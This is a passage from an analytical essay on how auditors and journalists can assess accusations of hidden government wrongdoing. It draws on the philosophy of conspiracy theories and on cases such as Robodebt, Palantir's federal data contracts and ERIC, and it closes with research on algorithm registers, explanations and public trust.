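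Most philosophers who write about conspiracy theories are now particularists, but much of the dispute is about definitions, as Boudry and Napolitano (2023) argue in *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism*. If a conspiracy theory is any explanation that involves a secret plot, nobody could sensibly reject them all, because the standard account of the 11 September attacks is one. If the term covers only unfounded claims about plots, everybody should reject them all, since they are unfounded by definition. Boudry and Napolitano add that every social scientist they have met accepts particularism on hearing the wider definition.

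The narrower definition doesn't help an auditor who has not yet investigated a complaint, because they would have to check the evidence before knowing whether the label applied. It would help to identify a flaw that bad conspiracy theories share and that an auditor can spot before checking.

Quassim Cassam criticizes particularism, the view that each conspiracy theory should be judged only on its own merits. In *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?* (2023), he describes conspiracy theories as speculative, contrary to received wisdom, convoluted, amateurish and self-sealing, which means that believers treat evidence against the plot as part of the plot. He thinks these features justify suspicion from the start, although people may then examine each theory on its merits. He also points out that professional journalists with an inside source exposed Watergate, not amateurs piecing together clues.

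Some of his criteria work badly for complaints about government software. The first people to know that their Robodebt debts were wrong were amateurs, but their payslips were better evidence than the department's calculations. Any suspicion that officials were hiding something had to be speculative, because the officials had the documents.

M R. X. Dentith, a leading particularist, accepts that some conspiracy theories deserve suspicion. Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, discusses four warning signs:

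- The theory is mature, having lasted for years without gaining any evidence.
- It is recurrent, repeating a story that has already failed.
- It is fantastical, contradicting what most people know about the world.
- The plot is defectible, so that somebody had good reason to expose it, yet nobody has.

According to Dentith, each of these justifies only a weak suspicion, which can help an investigator decide what to examine last but cannot replace the investigation. Robodebt illustrates the danger. By early 2019, the charge that the scheme was unlawful was two years old and the Ombudsman had cleared the scheme, so the charge could have passed for a mature theory. Tribunal decisions did support the charge, but they were unpublished.

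Dentith also suggests that a theory with two or more of these signs may deserve strong suspicion, but this is right only if the signs are separate pieces of evidence. Maturity and defectibility may both rest on the same fact, that nobody has come forward. Suppose nobody comes forward in 80% of false cases and 20% of true ones. The silence then lowers a claim that started at even odds to a 20% chance of being true. An investigator who counts the silence twice will put the chance at about 6%.

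Auditors and journalists should therefore judge each claim on its evidence, as particularists do, and use the generalists' warning signs only to decide what to check first. They have to defend their findings, and they can't do that by saying a claim sounded like a conspiracy theory. *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories* (Noordhof, 2025), which takes a moderate generalist position, separates practical reasons for vigilance from reasons for belief. High stakes may give an auditor good reason to check a badly supported claim without giving any more reason to believe it.

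Cassam would make an exception for racist conspiracy theories, which he thinks nobody needs to assess on their merits. When the podcast guest Jake Shields described Palantir as a means of enslaving non-Jews, a reporter could ignore the supposed Jewish plot and still ask to see the company's contracts.

### Four questions to ask about a claim

A useful complaint names a system, who is responsible for it and a record that would settle the matter. A Robodebt recipient could name the averaging method, the Department of Human Services and a set of payslips. But people can't name a system if they never learn that software was involved. False claims can also be precise. The Gateway Pundit's articles, for example, named ERIC, George Soros and a real grant. Precision makes a claim easier for an auditor to check, but it doesn't show how likely the claim is to be true.

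It also helps to ask what would prove the claim wrong. Keeley (1999) noticed that believers in a plot treat evidence against it as evidence for it, reasoning that the authorities must badly want the public to accept the official story. Benjamin Dow, who studies conspiracy beliefs, applies a similar idea to AI in The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form*. He considers it reasonable to suspect that AI companies withhold information. The belief that they are developing AI to eliminate jobs and make citizens dependent on a basic income goes much further, because it makes a plot the only explanation.

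Critics can be right to reject an official finding, because real plotters do produce misleading evidence. Those who rejected the Australian Ombudsman's clearance of Robodebt in 2017, for example, were right to do so. An auditor should therefore ask critics what evidence they would accept instead. A reasonable critic of Robodebt could have answered "the department's legal advice" or "a court ruling".

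Whether people change their minds when shown contrary evidence matters more than what they say would persuade them. Georgia's hand count and the Republican-commissioned review in Arizona did not change most Trump supporters' minds. This test can take years, and people can also hold a true belief stubbornly. Auditors should apply the same test to the agency. Human Services failed it when it kept averaging incomes after a tribunal member had explained why averaging could not prove a debt.

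The last question is whether the critics would object if their own party ran the system. Steve Bannon more or less answered it when he said he would have opened every show with the data-merging plan if it had been the Democrats'. But a partisan motive doesn't make a claim false. The Democrats who wrote to Palantir in June 2025 might have kept quiet under a Democratic president, yet court filings later showed that ICE had given the company a file of the kind they feared. Objecting to only one party's use can also be consistent if that party has promised to use the records for deportations and the other has not. The question is most useful when nobody can yet check a charge, because listeners have only the speaker's word.

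### The marks of conspiratorial thinking

*The Conspiracy Theory Handbook* (2020), by psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and climate communication specialist John Cook, gives a longer checklist of seven traits whose initials spell CONSPIR. The table shows how an honest critic could appear to have each one.

| Trait | What it means | How an honest critic can seem to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | Believing things that cannot both be true, such as that Princess Diana was murdered and that she faked her death | A large campaign includes people who disagree with one another |
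| Overriding suspicion | Refusing to believe anything in the official account | People whom an agency has misled stop believing its statements |
| Nefarious intent | Assuming that the plotters always mean harm | Some do, as when an Australian minister used claimants' files to discourage critics |
| Something must be wrong | Dropping particular charges but keeping the conclusion | Robodebt's critics misread the 20% figure but were right about the scheme |
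| Persecuted victim | Seeing oneself as both target and hero | The Australian government really did give Andie Fox's details to a journalist |
| Immune to evidence | Treating contrary evidence as part of the plot | Officials really had misled the Ombudsman who cleared Robodebt |
| Re-interpreting randomness | Finding a pattern in chance events | The Dutch families whom ministers treated as an isolated case were part of a pattern |

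Lewandowsky and Cook say that real plots come to light through internal documents, official investigations and whistleblowers, and they don't claim that their list of traits can uncover them. The traits describe habits of thought, which a single letter rarely reveals, so the list is more useful with correspondents an office has dealt with for years.

People who write in repeatedly can also distort an office's idea of public opinion. Lewandowsky and Cook cite an analysis of more than two million comments on a Reddit forum about conspiracies. Only 5% of the people who posted showed conspiratorial thinking, but they wrote 64% of the comments, about 34 times as many per person as everyone else. An office that counts messages instead of people will greatly overestimate how many people share a belief.

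### "The government is building a master database on every American"

Some of this claim is true, although it names no agency, system or record. An editor would do better to break it into parts and check each one separately than to discard it.

The claim became stronger as it spread. On 30 May 2025, the day of the *New York Times* report on Palantir, Raw Story's *Data firm is building 'detailed portraits of Americans' on Trump's order* (2025) said the company was already building a "master list" of personal information. In June, Common Dreams' *Dems Press Palantir on Trump-Era Contracts for 'Mega-Database' of Americans' Info* (2025) quoted a more cautious concern that the software "could be used" to violate Americans' rights. By September 2026, the headline of *Stargate* (Mark, 2026), a post on an investment blog, said Trump had hired Palantir "To Steal Data And Create Master Database On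 All Americans".

In the table, "documented" means that an order, contract or court filing supports the statement. "Disputed" means that the parties involved contradict each other, "unproven" means that no public record settles the matter, and "false" means that the record contradicts the statement.

| Part of the claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies are combining records they used to keep apart | Documented | Trump's order of March 2025 and court filings about Medicaid data |
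| Officials have broken legal limits in doing so | Documented for Medicaid | Health officials sent ICE a file that went beyond a judge's limits |
| Palantir is involved | Documented | Federal contracts, and ICE's transfer of that file to the company |
| The result will be one central database | Disputed | Privacy campaigners allege it in court, and Palantir denies building one |
| It will cover every American | Unproven | The Medicaid agreement could cover nearly 80 million people, less than a quarter of the population |
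| Palantir steals the data | False | The agencies already held the records and gave the company access |
| The *New York Times* found a master database | False | It reported that agencies were using more of Palantir's software and merging data |

The disputed part is in the courts. EPIC has sued to stop what it calls a master database of US citizens, which it says violates the Constitution, the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act. In late October 2026, *EPIC, League of Women Voters and LULAC Sue Trump-Vance Administration* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that the three groups were challenging Homeland Security's collection of voter records. These are the plaintiffs' accounts. Newsroom America also reported that an Alaska court had refused to dismiss a case about the state giving its voter rolls to the Justice Department, which means only that the case can continue.

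Part of the dispute is about what counts as a "database". If agencies store their records separately, Palantir can truthfully deny that a master database exists, even if an official can search all the records by typing one name. It is more useful to ask who can search which records, and for what purpose.

Few people have seen the documents needed to answer that question. Nicole Bennett writes in Techdirt's *How Palantir Is Mapping Everyone’s Data For The Government* (2025) that the fine print of such contracts rarely reaches the public, and American Oversight was still suing for records on the use of Palantir's tools in July 2026. A Privacy Act notice describing a combined system would help answer the question, but the absence of one would not, because an agency breaking the law might not publish it.

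An editor could meanwhile print a narrower claim, that federal agencies are combining records on millions of people, partly with Palantir's help, and have violated limits set by a court. This claim is less dramatic than the original but gives the administration something specific to answer.

### The cost of each mistake

An investigator can err by dismissing a true complaint or by taking a false one seriously. Which error is worse depends on whether the investigator only checks the false complaint or also acts on it.

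Checking a complaint is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the complaint is right, *L* is the harm that a successful check would prevent and *C* is the cost of checking. Suppose someone complains that a system is wrongly billing 1,000 people A$2,000 each, roughly the average Robodebt refund. *L* is then A$2 million, so a check that costs A$20,000 is worthwhile if the complaint has more than a 1% chance of being right.

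Cancelling the system requires stronger evidence than checking it, because scrapping a sound one also does harm. If that harm, *H*, is A$3 million, cancellation makes sense only if *p* exceeds *H* / (*H* + *L*), or 60%. A complaint with a 10% chance of being right therefore deserves a check but not a cancellation. The states that left ERIC went straight to cancellation on claims that some of their own officials knew to be false. Australia made the opposite mistake by continuing to collect debts while it had good reason to doubt them. A temporary halt to collection would have been easy to reverse.

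The formula for checking assumes that the check can find the fault, which the Ombudsman's investigation of Robodebt could not.

Auditors are also more likely to notice a wasted inspection, which appears in their records, than a wrongly dismissed complaint, which gets no follow-up. One remedy is to recheck a random sample of dismissed complaints. If an office dismissed 200 complaints, rechecked 20 and found one that was valid, its best estimate would be that it had wrongly dismissed about ten. With so small a sample, the true number could be anywhere from one to about 50, but the estimate is still better than assuming it was zero.

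### Who should judge when the government is accused

Some recent generalists think people should rely on experts. In *Genuine Generalism*, Thorpe and Kallestrup think much of the old dispute is merely verbal, but they defend a new version of generalism based on epistemic authority, meaning the word of those best placed to know. Keith Harris similarly defends suspicion of theories that contradict such authorities. Dentith (2026) replies that generalist claims are either too weak to justify dismissing anything or too strong to be true.

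Deferring to authorities is good advice about vaccines but much less helpful when the government is accused, because the authority may be the accused or may depend on the accused for its facts. Officials are poor judges of their critics, as their accusations of "woke" and foreign plots suggest. Shields (2022) argues in *Rethinking conspiracy theories* that conspiracy theories spread by dominant institutions are by far the most harmful, and that generalists wrongly concentrate on the powerless.

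A body independent of the agency, its minister and its software supplier should decide which complaints deserve attention. It needs the power to demand documents, staff who understand both the law and the software, and a budget that those it investigates can't cut. One such body isn't enough. Dutch judges upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, and two independent Australian bodies reached different conclusions about Scott Morrison. Complainants need a second route, such as an appeal to a court after an ombudsman rejects their case. Whoever rejects a complaint should publish the reasons, so that a journalist or a later inquiry can test them.

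A complaints office could cheaply reduce partisan judgement by hiding from its staff which party ran the system while they rank complaints. This would work for complaints about councils and benefits offices, but not for one about the president's own project, since the staff would know whose it was.

### Registers, audits and court disclosure

Public bodies in the Netherlands list some of their algorithms in online registers. For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people who ran or might use these registers and analysed 33 policy documents. She found that organisations disclosed information selectively, and that neither regulators nor campaign groups found the registers useful at the time. She concluded that the registers were a box-ticking exercise, though a meaningful one, because filling them in might make organisations more careful.

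That possible benefit resembles the one Bovens saw in published school reports. Nieuwenhuizen's interviews can suggest such an effect but not measure it. Her wider research, summarised in Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, found that organisations often improve their algorithms when they have to explain them, and that no single disclosure suits citizens, regulators and journalists alike.

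A register's contents depend on what officials count as an algorithm. A department could easily have left out Robodebt's averaging, which was simple arithmetic. On the Dutch government website NL Digital Government, officials who promote the country's register advise colleagues not to get stuck on definitions and to be proud of what they share. This may encourage organisations to join, but it may also lead them to list mainly the algorithms they are proud of.

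Britain has a similar scheme, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which gives public bodies a common format for describing their tools. For *Exploring Police Perspectives on Algorithmic Transparency*, Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues interviewed British police about what the standard would mean for them.

Audits and lawsuits have a better record of finding faults, although this evidence comes from individual cases, not experiments. Los Angeles's inspector general uncovered false stolen-car alerts, but Flock's own audit tools missed a Milwaukee officer's searches for his girlfriend's car. Audits can also miss problems outside their scope. The Australian audit office's review, for example, did not stop Robodebt, whose main defect was legal.

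Lawsuits uncover records that no register would contain. Techdirt's *ICE Illegally Scooped Up Medicaid Data, Then Shared It With Palantir* (2026) stresses that court proceedings exposed the transfer. A court can also make officials answer follow-up questions, which is how the states learned that copies of the Medicaid file still existed. But litigation is slow and requires a plaintiff who already knows enough to sue.

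### Reasons given to the person affected

Explanations raise trust in some experiments. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) used two scenarios, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. He varied whether the algorithm was open to inspection (accessibility) and whether people received understandable reasons for its result (explainability). Explanations affected trust more than access did, and some of the effect extended to trust in the official involved. But the effects were not consistent across the two scenarios.

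Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the experiment in China in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*. They confirmed that explanations increase trust, but found that access to code or data also mattered and that the effects were larger where officials had more discretion. The benefit of explanations therefore looks fairly robust, while the benefit of publishing code or data may depend on the country.

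The content of an explanation may hardly matter to citizens' trust. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In one, 717 people saw an explanation of the procedure, of the reasons, or of both. All three raised trust a good deal, and by similar amounts. In the other, with 1,005 people, telling citizens what else they could do raised trust slightly more. The researchers suggest that citizens respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation is like.

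This is a problem for using explanations in oversight, because if a vague explanation raises trust as much as a precise one, a misleading explanation might too. An Australian letter that clearly explained the mismatch with tax records could have led someone to accept a debt they did not owe. Researchers could test this by putting an error in half of the decisions and counting how many people notice it with each kind of explanation. An explanation that helps people catch errors is useful to an ombudsman even if it lowers people's trust.

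### Disclosure and trust in government

Other kinds of openness have produced weaker results. In *Latent transparency and trust in government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin expected Americans to trust agencies more after learning about their rights under the Freedom of Information Act, but in two survey experiments that knowledge generally made no difference or slightly lowered trust. In the three experiments in Grimmelikhuijsen's thesis, *Transparency and trust*, transparency also did not raise trust, and it could reduce trust if people were disappointed by how open the government was. He calls transparency a "hygiene factor", meaning that people miss it when it is absent but don't reward it when it is present.

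Studies that don't use experiments often find a positive link between government openness and public trust. Ripamonti, in a doctoral thesis at Bocconi University, warns that many of them measure both from the same source. If one survey asks people whether the government is open and whether they trust it, those who like the government will tend to say yes to both. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2016), in *Transparency and Trust in Government*, describe earlier results as mixed. It is also unclear whether openness reduces belief in conspiracy theories, since Zhao's team found no link between how transparent people thought AI was and how strongly they believed conspiracy theories about it.

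An agency may lose trust by disclosing that it uses AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI in their work. They studied people such as supervisors and professors rather than governments, but if the same holds for officials, agencies have a reason not to disclose their use of AI unless the law requires it.

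Disclosure could be working despite these null results, because effective disclosure should raise trust in sound systems and lower it in faulty ones. Suppose half of the systems are sound, and disclosure raises trust in them by 0.3 points and lowers trust in the others by 0.3 points. The average effect is zero, even though trust has moved in the right direction in both cases. To detect this, an experiment would need to vary both the quality of the system and the amount of disclosure.

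### Corrections before and after a false claim spreads

False claims about one institution can reduce trust in others. Lewandowsky and Cook cite an experiment in which a conspiracy theory about manipulated unemployment figures lowered trust in unrelated government services, including local schools. A rumour about a welfare algorithm might likewise reduce trust in the ombudsman who handles complaints about the algorithm.

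Their handbook reports the direction of effects but not their size. Prebunking, which means warning people about an argument and refuting it before they encounter it, worked better against anti-vaccination conspiracy theories than correcting them afterwards. Corrections still helped people who were already unlikely to hold the belief. Accurate facts countered the claim that Barack Obama was born abroad, and links to fact-checkers countered one about the Zika virus. An appeal to empathy for Jews did not weaken antisemitic theories.

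Committed believers were harder to reach. After seeing corrections on Facebook, they liked and commented on conspiracist posts even more. Lewandowsky and Cook recommend using former believers as messengers and advise against ridiculing committed believers, although ridicule has worked with general audiences.

Governments should be careful with prebunking, because it can protect a false official account as well as a true one. In 2017 the Australian government could have used the Ombudsman's report to warn the public against rumours that Robodebt was unlawful. Lewandowsky and Cook cite Iraq as a warning. American officials tried to blame the absence of weapons of mass destruction on the country's history of concealment instead of admitting that they had inflated poor intelligence, and the attempt backfired.

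Prebunking also requires predicting the rumour. Hardly anyone on the far right discussed ERIC before the first Gateway Pundit article, so election officials had little reason to prepare an answer. They could still have published a short account of who paid for the system, what data it held and how a voter could correct an error, which would have been useful even if no one had attacked it.
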